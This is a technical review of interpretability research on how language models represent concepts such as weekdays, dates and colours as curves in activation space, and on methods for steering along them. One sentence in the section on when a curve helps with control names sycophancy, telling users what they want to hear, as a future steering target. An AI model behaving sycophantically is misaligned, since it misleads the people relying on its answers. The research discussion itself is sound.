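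Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran the same four tasks at the same layer but restricted both paths to 64 components. On their version of the score, the chord and the curve were almost identical for weekdays (0.1014 and 0.1011), and the chord did slightly better for months and ages. But this isn't a clean replication, because neither path moved the model much on weekdays. A day of the week was its top prediction at fewer than 5% of the points.

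The prompts may explain why. Wurgaft and colleagues used 49 weekday questions, whose activations can vary in at most 48 dimensions, so 64 components capture all the variation. Oozeer and colleagues used 21 wordings of each question, so their activations varied in many more dimensions, and the part they left unchanged may still have encoded the original answer. A fairer test would replace the same part of the activation on both paths, after confirming that replacing it changes the answer.

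### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 evenly spaced points on the behaviour curve, for example between the typical outputs for Thursday and Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from the chord and adjusted ten control points of a new spline, within the first 32 principal components, to bring the model's outputs closer to the targets. It used no information about the activation curve except the two end centroids and the choice of components.

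They measured how close the resulting path came to the activation curve with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distances from the path to the curve}}{\text{squared distances from the path to its own mean}}$$

where both are sums over the points on the path. A path that lies exactly on the curve scores 1.

| Task | Path found from outputs | Chord |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
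| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search clearly moved away from the chord and towards the curve, though less completely when the concept was age. This is better evidence than the distance correlations because the researchers did not build the path from the centroids of the intermediate days.

Some agreement is to be expected so near the output, though. At the very end, the model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final activation $h$ with a fixed vector $u$ for that token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which gives

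$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{Tue}}}{p_{\text{Mon}}} = (u_{\text{Tue}} - u_{\text{Mon}})\cdot h$$

The relative probabilities of seven days therefore determine six linear functions of the activation, and seven centroids span at most six dimensions around their mean. If layer 28 fed directly into the softmax, any path with the right outputs could differ little from the curve in the directions that distinguish the days. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the natural geometry for activations that feed directly into a softmax is that of the output probabilities.

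Llama still runs three layers and a rescaling step after layer 28, so the match isn't automatic, but it is much less surprising than it would be at layer 10. The $R^2$ compares the paths only in the directions that hold 99% of the activation curve's variance, so it doesn't measure how they differ in other directions.

### Surfaces, and a car in a valley

The same approach works for concepts with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues used the grids that Llama builds from random walks in a prompt, with 25 words on a five-by-five grid and 81 words on a cylinder. They fitted a smooth surface through the centroids, using each word's known position. When they steered along one coordinate of the grid, the predicted position moved up or down a column without drifting sideways. Steering along a chord again made the predicted position jump. As with the weekdays, the fitted surface passes through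 every centroid by construction.

They also varied the model's confidence. They asked the larger Llama-3.1-70B which day comes a given number of days after another, up to 20, and grouped the centroids by the number of days added. The groups formed a stack of weekday circles, and the model was less certain of its answers when the number was larger. Steering around the circles for the first three groups, which covered up to 15 days, still produced the days in order, but the probability was more spread out in each successive group. This suggests that researchers could adjust the answer and the model's confidence separately.

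The researchers also tested steering on a concept whose intermediate values certainly exist, the position of a car in a video. They trained a small network on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The network predicts the next video frame from the previous one and the driver's action. It first encodes each frame as 64 numbers, and these activations trace a curve as the car's position changes. Steering along the curve produced frames of a car moving smoothly up the hill, while steering along the chord produced frames of a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination.

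These pictures are good evidence because the network had to draw the car at positions between the two endpoints. The distance correlations, 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 along chords, add little evidence because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for this task from each activation's distance to points on the activation curve itself. The two curves were therefore bound to correspond closely.

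### The late layer and the restricted output

Smooth changes in a model's answers are weaker evidence when researchers intervene near the output, as they did here. Averaging over 16 questions can smooth the result further, since sharp switches at slightly different points on individual questions would average out to a gradual change.

Wurgaft and colleagues could not have run the same test much earlier in the network. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on the same weekday questions, steering at the answer position had no effect on the answer before layer 18 and reached 83% accuracy by layer 31. At earlier layers, researchers have to steer at the weekday token, and the output then changes in steps. The smooth curve at layer 28 therefore describes answers the model has already largely computed, and it can't show that the model reasons with intermediate days.

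The choice of outputs also makes a match more likely. The questions ask for a day, so the model concentrates its probability on the same seven words that define the concept. The score combines all other tokens into one category, so 30% probability on a sensible phrase such as "the next day" would count the same as 30% on nonsense. An output therefore counts as "natural" as long as it divides probability among the seven days and everything else in a familiar way.

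Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks display the concept directly in the output, and that they did not manipulate any quantity the model computes on the way to an answer. In their abstract, they nevertheless call geometry "the proper object for enabling principled control", which is a stronger claim than these experiments can support.

### When a curve helps with control

A researcher who only wants the model to answer "Friday" may not need a curve, because the straight and curved paths both end at Friday's centroid. The route matters when the goal is an intermediate value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives a clearer example than weekdays, because its intermediate values are meaningful. It studies a language model's predictions of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The goal was to start from the activations for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and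 raise the mean to 500. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 passed through 500, but made the predictions much too spread out. Following the curve of activations for intermediate means kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Following the curve has little advantage over a straight path if the shape is nearly flat between the two endpoints. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers models between personas, reports that the two paths almost coincide in such cases. It compares the distance along the surface with the straight-line distance to predict when the curved path will help.

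Fitting a spline also requires labelled examples of the intermediate values and knowledge of their order. Oozeer and colleagues avoided both requirements by using the model's outputs to train a small network to learn distances between activations, though they still needed a list of the words that count as answers. The network's paths scored better than the chord and the spline on weekdays and months but worse on letters and ages, although this method replaced the whole activation while the other two replaced only 64 components. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as targets for future work. These behaviours occur over whole responses, so researchers would first need a way to measure intermediate degrees of them.

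## Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

A curve fitted through seven weekday centroids has points everywhere between them, even if the model never produces activations there. A point halfway from Monday to Tuesday could represent midnight, an even chance of either day, or nothing at all. Gupta and colleagues tested these possibilities and found that the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B behave much more like seven separate states than like a continuous circle.

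### The case for a continuous week

Engels and colleagues had reason to look for points between the days, because the circle is irreducible under their strict definition only if such points exist.

In the plane of the unmodified weekday names at layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. The other days shifted the same way, and "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral can place intermediate times where we would expect them on the circle.

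The other evidence comes from steering. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama's layer 28 activations along the curve they had fitted, the model's output probability shifted smoothly from each day to the next.

Both results come from late layers of a 32-layer network. Engels and colleagues also didn't check whether words unrelated to time would shift the days as far.

### Steering from layer 2

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Llama's activations at layer 2, using plain sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They replaced the activation $a$ on the weekday with

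$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid of the day named in the sentence and $\sigma(u)$ is a point on the curve. They moved $u$ around the circle in equal steps and measured the model's output at the final full stop.

The output barely changed while the activation was near a day, then changed rapidly as the activation moved toward the next one. A plot of the total change against position on the circle therefore looks like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother slope.

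The choice of sentences doesn't explain the difference in results. On questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", steering the word "Monday" at layer 2 again produced stepwise changes, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced smooth ones. Gupta and colleagues also steered at layer 2, recorded the response at every layer from 3 to 31, and found that the contrast between the days and the gaps grew as the signal passed through more layers. The smooth result at layer 28 is therefore weak evidence for a continuous representation of the week.

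### Seven spokes of low sensitivity

To measure sensitivity at a single point, Gupta and colleagues used the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. If $x$ is the activation at layer 2 and $r$ is the activation at layer 28 on the final full stop, its entries are

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial x_j}$$

A small push $\delta$ at layer 2 then changes the later activation by about $J\delta$. For a unit direction $t$, the length $\lVert Jt \rVert$ gives the sensitivity to pushes in that direction. The Frobenius norm combines all directions:

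$$\lVert J \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}$$

They computed this norm on a grid that covered the circle, its interior and a margin outside it. The map has seven minima, one at each day of the week. The low regions extend outwards from the days like spokes, which gave the paper its title.

The map looks dramatic, but the size of the effect depends on the direction of the push and on the model. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between the days than at them:

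| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row shows the same staircase, measured locally. In Llama, a small step along the circle has 3.71 times as much effect between two days as at a day. This difference barely changes the Frobenius norm, which combines 4,096 directions. If all directions were equally sensitive to begin with, making one of them 3.71 times as sensitive would raise the norm by less than 0.2%.

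The 12% rise in the norm must therefore come mostly from directions unrelated to the circle. This rise is better evidence that activations in the gaps are unusual, because it doesn't depend on which day the model reads. But the effect is modest in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL.

### Midnight on Tuesday

Sensitivity alone can't rule out that the gaps between days represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this possibility with prompts of the form "It was [time] on [day]", using 22 clock hours and all seven days.

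If each day filled its share of the circle, about 51 degrees, its earliest and latest hours should lie about 25 degrees either side of its centroid. The hours did shift the activation in the expected direction, with early times closer to the previous day, but the largest shift was 6.3 degrees. That is equivalent to about three hours if 51 degrees represents 24 hours. Neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart.

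Even this small shift may have little to do with time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect that Engels and colleagues had seen, but found that phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far.

Llama represents the hour, but not on the weekday circle. Nearly all (99.8%) of the variation between the average activations for different hours lies outside the weekday plane. Chris Olah had suggested that "midnight on Tuesday" should land between Tuesday and Wednesday if the circle is real. In Llama, it lands close to Tuesday, offset from it in a nearly perpendicular direction.

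To find out which movement matters to the model, Gupta and colleagues used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a clock time and computed the average predicted hour. They then moved the activation on the weekday in three ways, always by the same distance:

| Movement | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the circle, up to halfway to the next or previous day | under 0.02 hours |
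| In a random direction | under 0.03 hours |
| Off the circle, towards "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
| Off the circle, towards "late" | 1.1 hours later |

If the circle represented time, moving halfway to Thursday should be like moving twelve hours ahead, but it changed the predicted hour by only about a minute. Moving off the circle is an essential control because it shows that a push of this size can change the predicted hour when it is in the right direction. This is the strongest experiment in the paper. The main gap is that the time-of-day results come from Llama, while the original plot came from Mistral.

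### Torn between two days

Positions between days could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that mention two days with varying confidence, from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to the reverse of the first. They read the activation at the final full stop.

As in the worked example, an equal blend of Monday and Wednesday would lie closer to the centre and point towards Tuesday. The activations moved inwards as the wording became more balanced, and their average radius fell by 21% to 27%. But each still pointed towards one of the two named days rather than the day between them. It was off by about a fifth of the spacing between days, roughly the same as when the sentence was certain. When the wording came to favour the other day, most activations pointed towards that day instead.

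Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. This fits the earlier description of a weekday as a ray from the centre, with distance along the ray as its strength, because a doubtful Monday lies closer to the centre than a certain one.

The test works best for days two or three apart. The spokes for neighbouring days are so close that the clusters don't separate cleanly, which makes the evidence about uncertainty weakest for pairs like Monday and Tuesday.

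### Weekdays in ordinary text

Activations between two days might represent clock times or doubt about which day it is, but these are only two guesses. Running the model on web text is a broader search, because some of that text could produce activations between the days for reasons nobody has thought of.

Activations from the 49,678 FineWeb excerpts form seven distinct clusters once the effect of context is removed. Before that, activations for the same day scatter by 0.65 of the circle's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart, so the clouds overlap heavily and seem to fill the gaps between days. Most of the scatter comes from context that moves all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23.

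If a context meant "late in the day", it should turn all seven days around the centre by the same angle, and subtracting their average would not remove that rotation. But the clusters kept nearly the same orientation from one context to the next.

Ordinary text is therefore unlikely to fill the gaps often. Rare exceptions could still exist, because the excerpts are only 16 tokens long and few are likely to specify a time of day.

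### What low sensitivity proves

The inference that low sensitivity indicates separate states rests on earlier work on activation plateaus, which are regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, suggested that plateaus might be a form of error correction. This would make sense in a network that stores many features in superposition and so has to tolerate some interference.

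In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied stable regions using pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's to the other's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very", the output stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost steadily. Untrained networks showed no plateaus, and the jumps got sharper with training and with model size.

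There is also some evidence that plateaus distinguish real activations from artificial ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that activations built from SAE dictionary vectors lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. If the model normally produces activations at the seven days but not between them, we would expect sensitivity to be low at the days and higher between them.

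However, neither a step nor a slope shows whether a concept is continuous. "Very" and "in" produce the same kind of step as Monday and Tuesday, though they are not neighbouring values of one concept. "Mist" and "dust" produce a slope, but this does not imply a scale of substances between them. In larger models of the same family, Janiak and colleagues found less difference between similar and dissimilar pairs. They suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

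The steps may also reflect the later layers more than layer 2. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large get flatter with every layer between the intervention and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs fixed did not.

A toy calculation shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose each layer turns a position $p$ between two days, from 0 to 1, into

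$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

which is a gentle S-shaped curve. An activation that starts 20% of the way to Tuesday is 10% of the way after one layer, 3% after two and 0.3% after three. Layer 2 could therefore hold a perfectly continuous quantity that later layers round to the nearest day. But if they always round it, the model doesn't use the intermediate values, and that is what matters for most claims about the circle.

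Even if steering to a point between Monday and Tuesday had produced a sensible answer, that would not show that the model's activations ever reach that point without steering. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave models input vectors partway between those of two words. The models responded to some of these blends as if they had a meaning of their own, distinct from both words, although no text produces such a vector.

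### Seven words and one spline

Gupta and colleagues used sentences whose next word wouldn't be a weekday, so that the model would not be preparing to output one. Even with these sentences, the scores of the weekday names changed a lot as the researchers moved the activation around the circle.

As a control, they removed 14 weekday tokens from the output (each name with and without a leading space) and measured the changes again. The overall signal shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. They also looked for the words whose scores most regularly rose and fell seven times per circuit. None of the top words was a weekday, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekdays' vectors than random words' vectors were.

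The weekday names therefore amplify the pattern without fully explaining it. But removing the names from the output can't remove their influence on training. The training text contains only seven weekday names, so representing anything between them may have done little to improve the model's predictions.

Another weakness is the choice of a cubic spline, which is a smooth guess at the missing part of the curve. If the true intermediate activations followed a different path through the 4,096 dimensions, the spline would miss them, and the model might be sensitive along the spline only because it is the wrong path. The grid doesn't solve this, since it only extends the same spline towards and away from the centre.

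The spline can also cut inwards between the days. If the seven centroids were equally far apart, the spline's midpoints would lie about 15% closer to the centre than the centroids do. Shorter activations are more sensitive in every direction, because a push of a given size rotates them further and the network then rescales them. Shinkle and Heimersheim mention this effect in a footnote. It could explain some of Llama's 9% rise in random directions, but hardly the 3.71-fold rise along the circle.

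Gupta and colleagues respond that other researchers use the same spline to steer models, so its failure between the days matters in any case. This is a fair warning about steering. But the clock times and the web text are better evidence of what the model represents, because their activations come from real inputs.

### Points that stand for probabilities

In some representations, the space between the labelled points has a definite meaning. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state. The best the observer can do is keep a list of probabilities $\eta$, called a belief state, and update it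 after each token $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting $x$. The denominator (where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If a machine has three hidden states, any belief about which state it is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the middle of an edge represents an even chance between two. For one such machine, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that fractal in a plane of the transformer's 64-dimensional activation space. Projected onto that plane, each activation was close to the belief that its tokens implied.

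Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar structure in six open language models that had not been trained on these machines. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters in its prompt. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 machines. Moving an activation to a different belief shifted the model's predictions towards the ones that belief implies, but inserting a random belief did not.

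In these experiments, real inputs produce activations at the intermediate points, and the theory can be used to work out in advance what the model should predict from each one. Neither is true of the arc between Monday and Tuesday.

It is less clear how often models build such triangles from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for them and found only one cluster of features that both prediction and intervention tests supported.

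A ring of centroids also differs from a space of beliefs, as Jerpelea (2026) points out in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Jerpelea steered a language model along one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote ordinary text, and let the active direction switch only between neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text produced eight centroids in ring order.

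But just after a switch, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. Averaging them pulls each centroid towards its neighbours and can produce a ring that the model doesn't have. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components. A fainter ring remained in another plane, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

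### The same tests for temperature and colour

Weekdays are an unusually hard case for continuity because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work, and the curves for those concepts may not be as empty between the sampled points as the weekday curve.

Bhalla and colleagues give temperature as an example of a concept that varies along a line. Researchers could fit a curve through the activations for every ten degrees, and sensitivity at an early layer should then stay roughly level along it. Dips at 60 and 70 but not at 65 would suggest that the curve had missed the real path between them. Dips at every whole number would be harder to interpret, because a model may have a separate token for each number, as it does for each day. To avoid this problem, the prompt would have to imply a temperature without naming it, for example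 through a list of readings.

*The Shape of Beliefs* comes close to this design. It gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers and trained a separate probe to recognise each of several averages, such as 300, 350 and 400. The researchers could approximate the probe for 350 by interpolating between its neighbours. They argue that this would not work for unrelated classes such as cats, dogs and horses. This and the paper's steering results are good evidence that some curves have meaningful points between the samples, although the paper didn't measure sensitivity.

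For colour, photographs would make better inputs than words. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) notes that no two pictures of bananas have the same shade of yellow, while the token for "yellow" never varies. If the model represents hue continuously, pictures of intermediate shades should fill the gaps between the colour centroids, even after researchers subtract the rest of the picture's contribution. Spokes of low sensitivity at red, orange and yellow would instead suggest that the model sorts hues into named categories.

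Finally, moving an activation partway from one colour to another should make the model output the shade in between. The output format must be able to specify that shade, as a hex code can. If the model could answer only with common colour names, its answers would change in steps even if it represented hue continuously.

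## Searching for manifolds when the concept is not known in advance

An input sweep can only find a manifold for a concept the researcher thought to vary. The researcher also has to know the concept's values and their order, and it helps to know roughly what shape to expect. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Bhalla and colleagues found what looks like a manifold for the amount of measurement error in scientific prose, which few people would have thought to vary. Some newer methods need labels but not a known shape, and others need no labels.

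### Testing several shapes on the same labels

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) compares several proposed shapes on one set of labelled activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues introduced it in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. The researcher defines each shape by choosing a distance between labels. If $y$ is a date's position in the year, from 0 to 1, a circle corresponds to

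$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(|y_i-y_j|,\ 1-|y_i-y_j|)\big)$$

which is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. For a line, the distance is simply $|y_i-y_j|$. SMDS then looks for a linear map $W$ that gives the activations these distances, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2$$

Solving this directly is slow, so SMDS first computes ideal positions from the distances and then uses regression to map the activations onto them. For a circle, this is essentially the circular probe from the weekday experiments.

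Each shape gets a score on activations that the regression didn't use. The score, called stress, is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

A perfect fit has a stress of 0, and the square root of $S$ is the typical error as a fraction of the typical distance.

Tiblias and colleagues tested how well seven shapes fitted activations from short reasoning problems. Each prompt describes three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and ends with a question that one of the names answers. The label is the date or other time expression that belongs to the correct person. When the question asked who did something first, a circle of dates best fitted the activations at the last token. When it asked who did it in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best. Asking about warm or cold months gave two clusters.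 The sentences about the three people had the same form each time, so the question must have changed the shape. A researcher who finds a circle with one prompt therefore can't assume that the model represents dates as a circle in every task.

The scores are often too close to show which shape is right. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the stress was about 0.10 for a circle, 0.12 for a semicircle and 0.16 for a line. This means the circle's distances were typically off by 32% and the semicircle's by 34%. Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits on 500 resampled versions of the data and found that the circle's lead was statistically significant, but with enough resampling, almost any consistent lead becomes significant, however small.

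The evidence for season clusters has a different weakness. A linear map can send four tight clusters to almost any arrangement of four points in three dimensions, so every shape fits well. In the same model, the stress was 0.0011 for clusters, 0.0015 for a circle and 0.0018 for a line. These low values show that the season is very easy to read from the activation, but they are weak evidence for clusters over a ring of four seasons. Tiblias and colleagues make the same point about two clusters, which any shape can fit.

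The number of dimensions also favours some shapes. The analysis used three, which can hold at most four equidistant points, so the cluster hypothesis was bound to do badly on 365 dates. A fair test of whether the seven weekdays are unrelated points would need six dimensions.

SMDS does pass two checks. For durations, shuffling the labels raised the stress from 0.11 to 0.63, so the regression doesn't fit arbitrary labels well. At the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding noise within the subspace that SMDS found lowered accuracy on three tasks, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Like the deletion of the character-count subspace, the noise test shows that the model uses the subspace but not that the manifold's shape matters.

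The main limitation of SMDS is that it compares only the shapes it is given. If all seven are wrong, one will still have the lowest stress.

### Learning the shape from the labels

The Manifold Probe, the method with which Modell found patterns over the map of the United States, needs labels but no list of shapes. It fits each pattern, a smooth function $f$ of the concept value $z$, together with a linear readout of the activation $x$:

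$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2$$

The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect but useless answer. The probe finds the easiest function to predict first, then the next easiest, with each new function uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The fit penalizes functions that wiggle too much and readouts with large weights. A second regression then finds each function's direction in activation space.

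The Manifold Probe ranks functions by how well a readout can predict them, so it can find a concept with too little variance to stand out in PCA. It also works on data that a researcher could not arrange into a balanced template. Modell recorded Llama 2's activation at the end of the name of each of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody".

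The easiest function to predict was almost the same as the release year. Adding more functions turned the line into a curve, and after a rotation the top five roughly separated the decades. But these five were only moderately predictable, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on works the probe hadn't seen.

Modell also tried to steer the model on 1,400 works by adding a point on the fitted curve to the activation at the end of the title, then measured how likely the model was to give a release year within two years of the target. Steering had some success, mostly at layers 8 and 14, but no effect from layer 20 onwards. However, the added vectors were 100 times the length of the fitted ones, so the steered activations were far from the curve. The result shows that the directions influence the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the curve at its natural size.

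The probe assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is probably false for release dates. If most of the hip-hop songs in the data are recent, a direction for hip-hop helps to predict the year, and the probe will include it in the "time" manifold. The method also needs many examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models, unless the researcher first reduces the activations with PCA. The probe only fits smooth functions, so a smooth curve isn't evidence that the model's own representation is continuous.

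### How a dictionary covers a curve

Without labels, researchers usually turn to SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues asked what happens to a manifold when an SAE can only describe it with single directions. They distinguish three outcomes, which are easy to picture for a circle of months:

- In capture, a small fixed group of dictionary vectors spans the flat space around the manifold, and the whole group is active for every month. Two vectors are enough for a plane.
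- In shattering, each vector covers its own stretch of the circle. There might be twelve vectors, with one active for each month.
- In dilution, several vectors are active for each month and the groups for different months overlap, so the total is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, which the original search for weekday circles relied on. Tiling lets an SAE reconstruct a circle accurately with few active vectors. If twelve vectors are spaced evenly around a circle and only the nearest one can be active, the squared reconstruction error averages about 2% of the squared radius. If the two nearest vectors can be active, the reconstruction is exact and needs no more active vectors than capture does.

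Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised SAE would capture a manifold if some group of $k$ vectors in its dictionary spans the manifold's space and no two vectors in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a circle, that limit is 1/3. Neighbouring vectors in the twelve-vector tiling have a similarity of 0.87, so the theorem doesn't apply to an SAE that has already started to tile.

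To find out what real SAEs do, they trained five kinds on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold they had already found by varying inputs, they picked the dictionary vector that explained the most variance, then the one that explained the most of what remained, and so on. After each choice, they rebuilt the activations from only the chosen vectors and measured the $R^2$. If an SAE captures a manifold, $R^2$ should approach its maximum once the number of vectors reaches the manifold's extrinsic dimension. Instead, it kept rising well beyond that point, which they interpret as dilution.

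Some of the extra vectors may be unrelated to the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues knew exactly what each manifold contributed to an activation in their tests with artificial data, but those contributions are unknown for Llama, and prompts with different hex codes also differ in their letters and digits. Still, the individual features suggest tiling too. The manifold for years has some features that switch on every ten years and others that respond to a single decade. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide their curve in a similar way.

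Someone who reads SAE features one at a time can miss the manifold they tile. "Years ending in 3" can accurately describe a feature without showing that the years form a helix. Strengthening that feature alone may also push the activation off the helix instead of along it. Tiling could explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features, since there are many ways to divide the same curve. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the dictionary vectors matched poorly, but the features' responses to points on a given manifold matched well.

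### Putting the pieces back together

If SAEs break manifolds into pieces, finding a manifold requires working out which pieces belong together. The original cluster search on GPT-2 grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. This can fail when two vectors capture a circle, because they may be perpendicular, and when many vectors tile it, because those on opposite sides point in opposite directions.

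Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active instead. They set $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$ after allowing for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Capture should give positive couplings and shattering negative ones, so the method groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

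On three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature), these couplings separated the features much better than similarity of direction did, but counting how often features were active together worked about as well. The test used only three features per manifold. When the researchers ran the full search on one SAE, they found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as the group for measurement error and imprecision, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

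The result is promising, but the method is weakest under dilution, where it is most needed, because a manifold's features then have a mixture of positive and negative couplings and don't form a clear group. Bhalla and colleagues say current SAEs show this dilution, and they call such searches a workaround.

A more direct solution is to change the dictionary. The block-sparse featurizer, introduced in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), replaces single directions with small groups of them. It selects each group by the length of the activation's projection onto that group's subspace, as *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains. On an ideal weekday circle, this length is the same for every day, so the group switches on whenever a day is present, and the coordinates within the group identify which day it is. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports that such groups improve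 the recovery of manifolds. The researcher still has to choose the group size, and a group of two directions could not represent the six-dimensional curve for character counts.

### Many flat patches

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up the single dictionary of directions and divide activation space into regions. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), describes an activation in region $k$ as

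$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions in which activations there vary, $z$ holds the coordinates along those directions, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Each region is a flattened Gaussian cloud, or patch. Training adjusts all the patches together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. A chain of neighbouring patches can approximate a long curve, much as short straight segments can approximate a circle.

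Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 patches on 100 million activations from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every patch had ten directions. Some patches were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts, and others covered broad themes such as films. Neighbouring patches often had related meanings. One group covered emotions, with separate patches for happiness and surprise. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to compare 670 patches with their three nearest neighbours. By this measure, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

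Neighbouring patches that share a theme do not necessarily form an ordered curve. Patches for happiness and surprise, for example, can be neighbours without any path of intermediate emotions between them. A small shape such as the weekday circle may also fit inside one patch, since a patch has ten directions and a circle spans only two. The MFA would not then reveal the circle, because a Gaussian describes only the centre and spread of its points, and a ring can have the same centre and spread as a filled disc. The researcher would have to plot the coordinates $z$ to see the circle.

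The evaluation tested how well different methods isolate a piece of information that the model uses, such as the continent of a city or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers replaced that piece and scored how reliably the model's answer changed as expected:

| Model | Information | PCA | SAE | MFA | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
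| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
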